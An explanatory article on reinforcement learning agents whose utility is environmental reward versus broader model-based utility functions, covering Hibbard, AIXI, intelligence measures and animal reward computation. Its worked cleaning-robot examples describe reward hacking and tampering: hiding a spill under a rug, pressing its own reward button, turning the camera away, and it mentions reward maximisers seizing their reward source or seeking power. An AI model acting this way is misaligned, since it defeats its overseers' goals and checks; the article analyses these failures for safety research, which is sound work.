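# Agents whose only utility is reward from the environment, and the case for broader utility functions

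## Reward, utility and the assumption that joins them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies systems that learn from experience what to do. Each time the system acts, its environment responds and gives it a number, called the reward. The system tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. In decision theory, the general study of rational choice, a utility function assigns a value to every possible outcome, and a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. The standard theory of reinforcement learning joins reward and utility by treating the system as an agent whose utility at each moment is the reward it has just received.

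In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) and the book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Bill Hibbard argued that defining utility as reward from the environment is one special case among many, and a troublesome one. An agent that maximises a number it receives has a reason to seize control of whatever produces that number. The physical world also does not naturally provide such a number. Hibbard proposed keeping the utility function but dropping the requirement that its values come from outside the agent.

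### Histories, utility and value

In the standard textbook account, Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the agent is the learner and decision-maker, and the environment is everything outside it. At each discrete time step, the agent sends an action a and the environment returns an observation o. After t steps, the interaction history is h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ). Hibbard uses histories in place of decision theory's outcomes because the agent has no other information about how things have turned out. A utility function u assigns each history a number between 0 and 1.

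The justification for doing so comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in 1944 that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The two conditions that matter most here are that preferences are complete (of any two histories, the agent prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). These two are enough if one is willing to derive preferences among gambles from preferences among histories. The theorem does not restrict what the preferences are about.

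To choose well the agent also needs an environment model, written ρ, which gives the probability of each history. From it follows ρ(o | ha), the probability that observation o comes next if the agent takes action a after history h. Finally there is discounting. A dollar of profit next year is worth less than a dollar today, and in the same way a factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the weight of utility for every step that it lies in the future. The value v of a history adds up present utility and expected, discounted future utility:

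v(h) = u(h) + γ maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

Each of the two lines uses the value that the other defines. Starting from h, the agent considers each action a and every observation o that might follow it. Each pair gives a longer history hao, to which the top line applies again. Hibbard compares the procedure to looking ahead in chess. The agent takes the maximum over its own moves, because it will choose the best action, and a probability-weighted average over the environment's moves, because it cannot choose those. It then performs the action with the largest v(ha). Because u never exceeds 1, the total stays finite even if the interaction never ends. With γ = 0.9, it cannot exceed 10.

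Nothing in the recursion fixes u. Reinforcement learning fixes it by splitting each observation into an ordinary part and a reward, o = (o′, r), and setting

u(h) = r

where r is the latest reward. An agent with this utility function is a reward-based agent. The best-known example in theory is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent with unlimited computing power. The same recursion runs just as well on other choices, and Hibbard lists several that Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had studied a year earlier. For a goal-seeking agent, u is 1 at the step when its observations show that it has reached a set goal, and 0 at all others. A prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. A knowledge-seeking agent has u(h) = −ρ(h), so that it does best in histories which its own model held to be improbable. None of them receives a reward.

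### A cleaning robot with three utilities

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes ways that learning systems might cause accidents and illustrates many of them with a fictional office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for an environment free of messes, it might switch off its vision so that it sees none, or cover the messes with something opaque.

Suppose that such a robot works in a room with one coffee spill. At each step it receives a camera image and a number, which is 1 if somebody has just pressed a button by the door and 0 otherwise. A supervisor presses the button when she looks in and finds no spill. The robot's designers consider three utility functions:

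(a) The button utility is the latest number from the button.

(b) The camera utility is 1 if the latest image shows no spill, and 0 if it shows one.

(c) The room utility is the probability that the floor is clean, according to the robot's environment model and given the whole history.

Here is one history of four steps, with each function's score. The supervisor looks in at step 2 and then goes home.

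| Step | Action | Image | Button | (a) Button utility | (b) Camera utility | (c) Room utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks at the floor | Spill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Pulls a rug over the spill | Rug | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Rolls back the rug and mops | Clean floor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Turns the camera to the wall | Wall | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total, γ = 0.9 | | | | 0.90 | 2.44 | 1.47 |

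At step 2 the rug hides the spill from both the camera and the supervisor. The room utility stays at 0 because the robot's model includes the fact that rugs hide spills without removing them. At step 3 the floor is clean, but nobody is there to press the button. At step 4 the camera sees only a wall with no coffee on it, so the camera utility stays at its maximum. The room utility falls to 0.9 because somebody may have spilt something since the robot stopped looking at the floor.

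It would be a mistake to read the bottom row as a ranking. The three totals are on different scales, and what matters is which actions each function favours. So go back to the end of step 1, with the spill in plain view, and let the robot plan one step ahead. It can press the button itself, pull the rug over the spill, or mop. According to its model, mopping works with probability 0.8, and the supervisor, who is due at the next step, lifts the rug with probability 0.4. The expected utilities of the next step are:

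| Action | (a) Button utility | (b) Camera utility | (c) Room utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pull the rug over | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Mop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With the same model and the same recursion, the robot presses the button under (a), hides the spill under (b) and mops under (c). Present utility is 0 in all three cases, so the value of the history is 0.9 times the best entry in each column, which gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.72.

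If the designers put the button out of the robot's reach, mopping scores higher than covering the spill under the button utility, at 0.8 against 0.6. But this depends on how often the supervisor checks. If she lifts the rug less than one time in five, covering the spill becomes the better plan again. The room utility is also only as good as the model behind it, and a robot that had wrongly learned that rugs dissolve coffee would use the rug. Hibbard concedes this limitation in general terms. Ideally, an agent would compute utility from the actual state of the environment, but no agent can do this, so the choice is between observations and an inferred model.

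### Three questions in one debate

Arguments about reward often conflate three questions: whether a reward signal can express a given goal, where the reward is computed, and whether the agent's utility function is defined over the signal or over what the signal measures.

The goal of a clean floor is easy to express as a reward if the supervisor presses the button exactly when the floor is clean. Sutton and Barto give similar cases, including a walking robot whose reward is proportional to its forward motion and a maze in which every step before the exit earns a reward of −1. They also state the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a received number. A technical literature examines whether this is true of every goal. DeepMind (2021), for instance, reported a procedure that takes any finite environment and task, decides whether a reward depending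 only on the current situation can capture the task, and outputs such a reward if one exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is sometimes mentioned alongside the hypothesis but does not settle it. The thesis that utility split into rewards can be a basis for intelligent action needs a separate argument, though the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, which credits the thesis to David Silver and colleagues, states it immediately after the universality of utility.

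Where the reward is computed is a separate question. Mathewson (2024) points out in *The Reward Problem* that in practice the reward usually comes from a function that a person has programmed, while most research presumes that a meaningful signal is available to the agent at every moment and in any environment. Sutton and Barto count the computation of reward as external to the agent even when it happens inside an animal's body. With the camera utility, the program that checks the image for spills can run on the robot's own processor or in a box on the wall that transmits the result as a reward. As long as the robot cannot interfere with the box, it will reach for the rug in either case, so moving the computation inside the robot does not fix the problem.

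An agent that cares about the reward signal behaves differently from one that cares about what the signal measures only when the two differ. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a principal, the person whom the agent is supposed to serve, observes the state s and issues an inner reward equal to the principal's true utility, u*(s). The agent sees only r = d(u*(s)), where d stands for whatever the agent has done to the channel. If the channel is intact, d changes nothing, but if the robot holds down the button, d returns 1 whatever the state of the floor. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes the intended reward, the observed reward and the implemented reward function that is supposed to link them. In the cleaning example, the intended reward concerns the floor, the observed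 reward is the number that reaches the robot, and the supervisor with her button is the implementation. The robot can use the rug to corrupt the information she works from, or bypass her by pressing the button itself.

Reward can therefore express the goal and still lead a robot away from it. If the supervisor is perfectly reliable, the button utility and the room utility agree on every history in which only she presses the button. They disagree on histories in which the robot presses it, and a capable robot that maximizes reward will steer towards those histories. A robot with the room utility can also receive the button number without this problem, by treating a press as further evidence about the state of the floor.

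### Hibbard's complaint

Reward seems to have one advantage over every other utility function, which is that a designer can write down u(h) = r without knowing anything about the world. To write down the room utility, for example, the designer has to know that there will be floors and spills.

Hibbard disputes this by sorting agents according to what their designers know about the environment beforehand. If the designers know it completely, as with chess, they can program both the model and the utility function in advance. They may instead know something about an environment too complex to program, and he puts the physical world in this class. If they know nothing, they cannot write a utility function that refers to things in the environment, and an observed reward seems to be the only option left. Hibbard replies that an environment whose rewards accurately indicate what the agent should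 do is unusual, so designers who rely on reward are assuming significant knowledge of the environment after claiming to have none.

The point is sound, and advocates of reward partly accept it. Sutton and Barto say it is critical that the rewards truly indicate what the designers want, and they warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Everitt and colleagues question the standard framework's assumption that a designer can assign rewards such that maximising the received reward completes the task. The assumption plainly holds in some settings. Hibbard himself cites the DeepMind system that learned seven Atari video games with no instruction except to raise the score. Video games are built to report their scores accurately, whereas offices, roads and hospitals have no score until people define one.

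The complaint does not show that designers need more knowledge to use reward than to use the alternatives. Hibbard acknowledges that his own proposal, which computes utility from a learned model, also rests on prior assumptions, and he thinks a goal defined directly over observations is no better when designers know nothing. So the comparison has to depend on which assumption is safer to make and what happens when it fails.

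His book describes reward from the environment as "one particular form of utility function", the one that reinforcement learning has studied most. In that research the rewards are part of the problem, so the researcher may change anything about the agent but not the rewards. That is a sensible rule for comparing agents. Shane Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, for example, covers only agents whose utility is reward, since an agent free to bring its own utility function could assign 1 to every history and get the maximum score without doing anything. In what Hibbard calls ethical AI, the design of systems that help people and do not harm them, the utility function is part of the agent's definition, and therefore part of the solution that its designers are responsible for. On this view, u(h) = r is also a design decision, which lets whoever or whatever controls the button determine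 the robot's goals.

Hibbard goes further and holds that a utility function made of rewards cannot express ethical preferences. This is too strong as a claim about what rewards can express, because a supervisor who withholds reward whenever the robot has hurt somebody puts an ethical preference into the signal. The claim is true of the agent's definition, though, because u(h) = r contains no term for the floor or the people who walk on it, and a robot that holds down its own reward button satisfies it completely. Hutter, whose AIXI is the purest example of a reward-based agent, has since moved some way toward Hibbard's position. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to general utility functions, partly because people who want a safe system may want to specify its utility themselves.

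Specifying the utility function is the hard part. *Universal agents and utility functions*, a forum post, describes AIXI as maximising the height of bars on a screen, with no way to connect the bars to anything in the world. The post says that one can define utility over patterns in the world instead, but that this is strictly harder than specifying rewards, because somebody must describe the patterns that people value in a form the agent can recognise. For the cleaning robot, that means describing "spill" in a way that matches something in a model the robot has yet to learn. If nothing in the finished model matches, Hibbard writes, the agent fails or keeps learning in the hope of finding a match.

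## AIXI, an ideal agent defined by reward, and its extension to other utilities

The robot in the cleaning example started with a model of its environment, but a real robot would have to learn one. Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 to describe how an agent with unlimited computing power could learn a model of any environment that a computer can simulate. AIXI's utility is the reward it receives, but most of its design does not depend on reward.

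### Programs as hypotheses

AIXI treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the environment. Its designer first picks a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program q takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations as output. If the printed observations match the ones that the agent has received so far, AIXI keeps the program, and otherwise it discards it. Hibbard traces the method to two old pieces of advice: Epicurus recommended keeping every explanation that fits the observations, and Occam's razor favours the simplest. AIXI keeps all the matching programs but gives a program of |q| bits the weight 2^(−|q|), so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a history is the total weight of the programs that reproduce it:

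ρ(h) = Σ 2^(−|q|), summed over every q for which U(q, a₁…aₜ) = o₁…oₜ

To predict the next observation, AIXI compares the weights of the programs that print each possible continuation.

Suppose that the cleaning robot knows nothing about its button and that only three programs exist. In a 9-bit program, pressing the button never gives a reward. In a 10-bit program, every press gives a reward of 1. In a 14-bit program, the first two presses give a reward of 1 and later ones give 0. The weights are in the ratio 32 : 16 : 1, so the first press gives a reward with probability 17/49, or about 0.35. Two rewarded presses rule out the 9-bit program and leave the other two weighted 16 to 1, so the probability that a third press gives a reward is 16/17, or about 0.94. AIXI updates its predictions in the same way, but with infinitely many programs.

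AIXI then plans using the recursion from the previous section, with this ρ as the model. If both surviving programs predict a reward of 0.8 for mopping, a robot that looks one step ahead will press the button. An agent that looks further ahead also has a reason to experiment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, because an action that provides useful information leads to higher expected reward later. AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment.

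No computer can run AIXI, because the agent would have to work out which programs match its history. Some programs run forever without printing the next observation, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them all.

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent can earn more reward in one environment without earning less in another. This guarantee is weak, since, as Hibbard points out, agents that start with a good deal of knowledge about the Earth would do better on Earth, and nobody would want to ride in a car that AIXI was driving. Genewein and colleagues describe a stronger result, that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments using AIXI's own weights.

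However, the weights depend on the choice of U, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a bad choice can prevent AIXI from ever converging on optimal behaviour. For example, U might be a machine on which one of the shortest programs predicts that any action except pressing the button leads to zero reward forever. As long as pressing the button yields reasonably high reward, the agent will never try anything else, so it will never discover that the program is wrong. Making the agent explore deliberately can alleviate the problem.

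### Where reward enters

Reward has two roles in AIXI. It is part of each observation, so the programs have to predict it, and it is also the quantity the agent maximises, through u(h) = r. Removing the reward from the observations would leave the formula for ρ unchanged and give the programs less to predict.

Hibbard makes this explicit by writing a general agent as Π(ρ, u, w, A, O), where ρ is the prior probabilities, u the utility function, w the discounting, A the actions and O the observations. In AIXI, ρ is weighted by program length and u is reward. A designer can change u and keep ρ. In his book, Hibbard calls the method of learning a model the key idea of Hutter's theory and says that an agent whose utility function expresses ethical preferences can use it.

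In a rough parallel to AIXI, developers first train a language model to predict text and only later train it to pursue tasks. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the first stage can be seen as a limited approximation of AIXI's predictor, to which one could add planning, though they say the arguments for taking this approach all the way to superintelligence are incomplete.

Reward saves the designer some work because it appears as a number in each program's output, so AIXI can treat the program as a black box. An agent with the room utility would have to find what represents the floor inside each program, but a program can predict every camera image correctly without containing anything that obviously corresponds to a floor.

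### Measuring intelligence by reward

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used the same ingredients to define a measure of intelligence for any agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, where the total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the environment, so simple environments count for more. If the measure and AIXI use the same universal machine, AIXI has the highest possible score.

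Legg and Hutter chose reward because one cannot assume that a machine will understand instructions. An experimenter has the same problem with a rat, so she guides it with food instead of explaining its goal. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this makes a low score ambiguous, since the agent may have been unable to solve the task or may never have worked out what the task was.

Hibbard defends restricting utility to reward from the environment because an agent with its own utility function could win by valuing every history at 1. This is a good reason for a test of intelligence not to let agents score themselves, but it does not imply that an intelligent agent must have reward as its utility.

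Like AIXI, the measure depends on the choice of universal machine. Hibbard proved in 2009 that for any environment, some universal machine gives every agent a score of almost exactly half its expected reward in that environment. This could happen if the environment had a one-bit program, which would give it a weight of 1/2, and the programs for all other environments were enormously long. If that environment were noughts and crosses, an agent's score for general intelligence would depend almost entirely on how well it played the game. Legg and Hutter suggested restricting the choice of machine, for example to the one with the fewest internal states.

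The measure already covers many goals, since two environments with the same physics and different rules for paying reward count as two environments. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, separated the goals from the environments and gave each its own weights. He restated the definition in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). A goal g is a function that turns a stretch of history into rewards, and the agent receives the goal as an input. Leaving out a factor for the time-scale on which each goal makes sense, the score is

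Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) w(g, μ) V(π, μ, g), summed over environments μ and goals g

where ν(μ) is the weight of the environment and w(g, μ) is the weight of the goal in that environment. A second version divides each result by the computing resources that the agent used to get it.

In an environment with two goals, cleaning and chess, a specialist robot might score 0.9 at cleaning and 0.1 at chess, while a generalist scores 0.5 at both. If cleaning has a weight of 0.9 and chess 0.1, the specialist wins by 0.82 to 0.5. If the weights are swapped, it loses by 0.18 to 0.5. Under the original weights, if the specialist uses four units of computing and the generalist two, dividing each score by the computing used gives 0.205 for the specialist and 0.25 for the generalist, so the generalist wins.

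Goertzel wanted to describe the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised for particular goals and surroundings. His measure does this better than an average over all computable environments, most of which nobody will ever encounter. It also solves the problem of generous utility functions without restricting what goals can be about. The examiner sets the goals, so a goal that assigns 1 to every history raises every agent's score by the same amount.

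However, the score means little until somebody chooses both sets of weights, and as the two robots show, that choice can decide the ranking. Legg and Hutter's measure requires choosing only one machine. Goertzel's sum may also fail to converge, in which case the agent has no score. Although the goals vary, the agent still receives rewards computed by a function supplied from outside.

### Utility without reward

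Wyeth and Hutter remove reward from AIXI. One reason they give is that a reward-maximising agent would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever kind of reward they gave it. They also observe that leading AI systems are now trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, so reinforcement learning is a less obvious starting point for a general theory than it was in 2000. Decision theory has also never required utility to be a sum of rewards.

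Hibbard and Orseau, among others, had proposed AIXI-like agents with different utility functions. *Universal agents and utility functions* also proposed such agents. When a reader asked in the comments under that post whether AIXI's Pareto optimality would survive the change, the writer was quite sure it would but had not written down a proof. Wyeth and Hutter believe they are the first to rigorously define a general class of utility functions for such agents and to show how to define the best policy for each.

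In the previous section, a utility function scored each step and the agent added up the discounted scores. Wyeth and Hutter instead assign one number to the agent's whole history of actions and observations, which may be infinitely long. This number can be a discounted sum of rewards, or of the camera or room utility. It can also depend on the history in ways that cannot be split into scores for separate steps.

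The extension of AIXI to other utilities requires the utility function to be continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision, whatever happens afterwards. Discounted sums satisfy this condition. With γ = 0.9 and step utilities between 0 and 1, everything after the first 50 steps can change the total by at most about 0.05. A function that assigns 1 if the floor eventually becomes clean and stays clean forever, and 0 otherwise, is not continuous, because no finite part of a history determines which value it gets.

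Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy may not exist if the utility function isn't continuous. In their example, an agent can press a button once, and it receives 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. It would get 0.9 at step 10 and about 0.91 at step 11. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is optimal. Discounting by 0.9 per step would restore continuity and make step 4 the best time to press. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy always exists for continuous utility functions.

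Continuity also rules out unbounded utility, because there are only finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. The theory therefore does not cover an agent that values every additional clean floor equally, without limit. According to the forum post, if utility is unbounded and the set of possible observations is infinite, expected utilities can diverge, and the agent can no longer compare them.

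### Hypotheses that stop predicting

AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can sum to less than 1. This matters less when utility is reward, but Wyeth and Hutter had to deal with it to generalise the utility function. We can see it by adding a fourth program, 13 bits long, to the button example. The program gives a reward of 1 for each of the first two presses, then runs for ever without printing anything else. After two rewarded presses, the weights of the three remaining programs are 16 for "always pays", 1 for "stops paying" and 2 for the new one. The third press gives a reward with probability 16/19 and no reward with probability 1/19. The remaining 2/19 is not assigned to any observation. AIXI cannot remove such programs in advance, because no algorithm can identify them all.

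One response, used in Hibbard's version of AIXI, is to ignore the programs that have stopped producing output and rescale the probabilities of the rest, which brings the probability of payment back to 16/17. Wyeth and Hutter consider two other ways to interpret the missing probability.

The 2/19 is usually interpreted as the agent's chance of dying, meaning that the interaction ends after the second press, and the designer has to decide how good it is for a history to stop there. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, under this interpretation, the agent's predictions correspond to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories, so the agent maximises expected utility in the usual sense. When utility is reward, AIXI's standard value formula already fixes how good stopping is, because an agent that has stopped receives no further reward. If all rewards are negative,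 a future with no rewards is the best one available, so the agent will try to die, a consequence that Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter studied in 2016.

The other interpretation treats the missing probability as ignorance. On this view, something still comes next after a program stops printing, but the program gives no prediction of it. The agent therefore has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations. It needs a rule for making decisions with this set, and Wyeth and Hutter examine one based on the Choquet integral. For nonnegative utilities, this integral is the area under a curve that shows, for each level b, the probability that utility is at least b.

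Suppose that the robot is considering scrubbing a stain. According to its model, the floor ends up spotless with probability 0.5, which gives a lifetime utility of 0.9, and faintly marked with probability 0.3, which gives 0.4. The other 0.2 is missing. If these are the only two possible outcomes, utility is certain to be at least 0.4, so the first part of the area is 0.4 × 1. Between 0.4 and 0.9, only the spotless floor counts, which adds 0.5 × 0.5. The integral is 0.65. One gets the same answer by giving all the missing probability to the worse outcome:

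| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Calculation | Value of scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with utility 0 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 | 0.57 |
| Ignorance, with the Choquet integral | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Rescaling | (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4) ÷ 0.8 | 0.71 |

If the robot could instead leave the job to a caretaker for a guaranteed utility of 0.6, it would do so under the first treatment and scrub under the other two.

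As the table suggests, the Choquet integral is pessimistic. It always equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. Wyeth and Hutter also show that it is equivalent to the death interpretation when a history that stops is given the utility of its worst possible continuation. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, so the two interpretations agree. This is why Hutter's original formula for AIXI's value is a special case of the Choquet integral.

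The two interpretations can also recommend opposite actions. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-in-two chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t are weighted by 2^(−t). Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. Under the death interpretation, always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. Under the ignorance interpretation, the worst that can follow an ending is a reward of 1 at every step from then on, since this environment has no lower reward. Wyeth and Hutter note that action 2 is then worth more than 2/3, and the full calculation gives 4/3. The agent is supposed to be pessimistic, but it chooses action 2 because none of the outcomes it considers is as bad as death.

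Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to reflect a real chance of death. But they concede that viewing it as ignorance does not justify assuming the worst either, and they suggest looking for a principled way to rescale the probabilities instead. A physical robot that treats a possible shutdown as mere ignorance about its next observation may take risks that its owners would not.

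### What a computer could approximate

The ignorance interpretation has one technical advantage, which concerns lower semicomputability. A quantity is lower semicomputable if an algorithm can produce estimates that never decrease and that approach the true value, though nobody can tell how close any estimate is. AIXI's probabilities are lower semicomputable because running the programs for longer can reveal more output but never removes any.

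Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value of the best policy is also lower semicomputable if the utility function is continuous and lower semicomputable. This holds because the algorithm starts from the worst case for any program that has not yet printed its next observation, so further output can only raise the estimate or leave it unchanged.

The death interpretation does not guarantee this. If negative rewards are allowed, a program that seems to have stopped may later output one, and the estimate must then be lowered.

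The new result has little practical benefit. It does not directly improve on earlier work by Hutter and Jan Leike, which showed how an algorithm can approximate AIXI in a weaker sense, with estimates that may rise and fall before they settle. The new result may help to prove that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, converges to the ideal agent. Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and "not very deep".

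### Who specifies the utility function

The generalisation replaces reward in AIXI's definition with an unspecified utility function. Wyeth and Hutter want users to be able to specify this function, but their theorems do not show how to do so. An optimal policy exists for both the discounted room utility and the discounted camera utility, and the optimal policy for the camera utility may still involve a rug. The original reward-based agent also satisfies the theorems' conditions.

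The broader utility functions also take only actions and observations as inputs. One commenter on *Universal agents and utility functions* objected that an agent with only sensory data has to be taught the difference between real and apparent utility, which is hard when a superintelligent agent is looking for gaps in the definition. Removing reward from the observations does not answer this objection, because an agent may be able to tamper with its camera as well as its reward button.

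The designer of a reward-based agent can put off part of this work by deciding case by case when to press the reward button, while the designer of a utility-based AIXI has to write the whole utility function in advance, including how good it is for the agent to stop existing. But then nobody can change the agent's goal by taking over the button.

More recent accounts of the theory still use reward by default. Genewein and colleagues, including Wyeth, Hutter and Legg, introduce AIXI with a scalar reward at every step and use Legg and Hutter's measure to place human-level and superhuman systems on a single scale. They describe the reward signal as giving the agent partial information about its task. But in AIXI's equation the task is to collect reward, so the agent can learn from the signal only how to get more reward. Reward can be evidence about something else only if the utility function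 is about something other than reward, as in the agents that Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011.

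## How animals and people compute what is good for them

AIXI receives its reward as an already computed number in every observation. An animal sees a berry and tastes its sweetness, or feels the warmth of another animal's body, but receives no number for how good these are. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, call this the "reward paradox". In nature, nothing outside the animal measures the consequences of its actions, and animals have no obvious channel for reward apart from their ordinary senses. An animal therefore has to infer the value of a sensation such as the taste of an apple.

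Laboratory experiments can hide how much the value of a reward depends on an animal's needs. When a thirsty monkey works for juice, a researcher can treat the volume of juice as the reward, and the model fits well. It stops fitting once the monkey has drunk enough, but researchers typically end the session then. Outside the laboratory, animals and people store what they gain as body fat or savings, and these stores change what they need next. Points in a video game usually don't change what the agent collecting them needs.

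Living agents therefore support Hibbard's complaint that reward from the environment is an unrealistic special case. But an animal could compute reward inside its own brain and still care about nothing except that reward. The evidence that animals compute value internally is strong, but it is much harder to show that they aim at anything other than the resulting signal.

### Hibbard's dogs, film and drug

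Hibbard's own evidence comes from introspection. While writing his 2012 paper, he could not see his dogs but was confident that they were in the kitchen, and because he could not hear them, he believed they were resting. Their happiness is one of his motives, and he judged from his mental model of them, without current observations, that they were reasonably happy. He also considers watching a film on television, which would fill his senses with events that are not happening. Because he knows that films are make-believe, what he sees changes his model of an imaginary world but not his model of the real one. These reflections led him to propose model-based utility functions, which compute utility from an agent's learned model of the world.

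In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) uses his model of the world to predict that if he became addicted to methamphetamine, he would stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife. He judges the choice by what he values now, so he decides against taking the drug. These reflections led him to propose model-based utility functions, which compute utility from an agent's learned model of the world.

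The examples show that a person can describe his motives in this way, but the theory that people maximise an internal reward can also explain all three. Perhaps Hibbard likes to picture his dogs resting, and perhaps he avoids methamphetamine because he expects addiction to bring more misery than pleasure. To separate the two accounts, one could offer him a pill that would make him permanently and falsely certain that his dogs were happy. He would presumably refuse it, but perhaps only because the thought of neglected dogs is unpleasant when he makes the choice.

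People learn their conclusions through introspection, but not the computation that produced them. And some people become addicted to methamphetamine, although they have models of the world too. Hibbard acknowledges that an agent needs an accurate model, and that an inaccurate one causes simpler failures. For example, a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. The examples are a good source of ideas for designing an agent, but finding out how brains compute value requires experiments on brains.

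### Rats that worked for an electric current

James Olds and Peter Milner found in the 1950s that electrical stimulation of the brain could act as a reward. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds connected an electrode in a rat's brain to a stimulator, placed the rat in an open field, and pressed a hand-held button to deliver quarter-second bursts of current. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst.

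In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) reported an experiment in which rats could electrically stimulate their own brains. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* recounts that the rats pressed a lever again and again just for a brief pulse to the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain, and that the pulse reinforced pressing about as well as natural rewards do. The effect depended on where the electrode was placed. In one early survey of 76 electrodes in rats' brains, the animals repeatedly stimulated themselves at 36, avoided stimulation at 11, and showed no motivational effect at the other 29.

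The current did not feed the rats or give them anything to taste or smell. If it can reinforce behaviour as well as food does, then food probably also reinforces behaviour through activity that the brain generates. This supports Hibbard's view of where animals compute reward.

The rats give less support to the idea that animals care about outcomes in the world. Hibbard describes them as neglecting food to activate a wire in their brains, which a rat whose goal was to be well fed would have no reason to do. The term wireheading, which means obtaining a high reward signal by acting on the signal or its source, comes from these rats. Hibbard considers them a precise analogy for a reinforcement learning agent that tampers with its own reward.

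However, the current may simply have strengthened whatever the rat had just done. In that case the rat would press the lever more often without having the current as its goal, just as a person can acquire a habit without wanting it. The rat also did not know there was an electrode in its head, so it could not have knowingly chosen a signal over what the signal normally indicates. The lever pressing is compatible with both interpretations.

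### Reward as a fall in bodily need

If the brain generates reward, there should be some rule by which it does so. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed one based on homeostasis, the process by which organisms keep quantities such as temperature and blood glucose within narrow bounds. They represent the body's state as a list of such quantities, H = (h₁, …, h_N), each with a set point hᵢ*, its ideal level. The animal's drive D measures how far the body is from all its set points together:

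D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m control how steeply drive grows as the body departs from its set points. If eating or drinking something changes the body's state by K, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

With n = m = 2, drive is the ordinary straight-line distance to the set points. Suppose that an animal is 6 units short of water and 8 units short of food. Its drive is √(36 + 64) = 10. If it drinks 6 units of water, it is short only of food, so its drive falls to 8 and the reward is 2. The same drink has a different value in other states:

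| State before drinking | Water shortfall | Food shortfall | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty and hungry | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Thirsty but fed | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0 | 8 | 8 | 10 | −2 |

The drink is worth less to the hungry animal because most of its drive comes from hunger, which water does not reduce. The animal that was not thirsty ends up with 6 units too much water, so the drink is a punishment.

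Keramati and Gutkin need n > m > 1 to reproduce several facts about behaviour together, including that food becomes more rewarding as an animal gets hungrier. If thirst is the only need, and n = 4 and m = 2, drive is the square of the shortfall. One unit of water is then worth 36 − 25 = 11 to an animal that is 6 units short, and 4 − 1 = 3 to one that is 2 units short.

They also prove that an animal which maximises its discounted reward thereby minimises its discounted distance from the set points. Their proof uses continuous time, but the idea is easy to see in discrete steps. If Dₜ is the drive at step t, the discounted sum of rewards is

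Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change D₀, so it can increase the total only by reducing the discounted drives in the second bracket. This holds only if γ is less than 1. Without discounting, the total depends only on where the body starts and finishes, so an animal could come close to starving without lowering its total reward, as long as it recovered. Keramati and Gutkin suggest this as a reason why animals discount the future.

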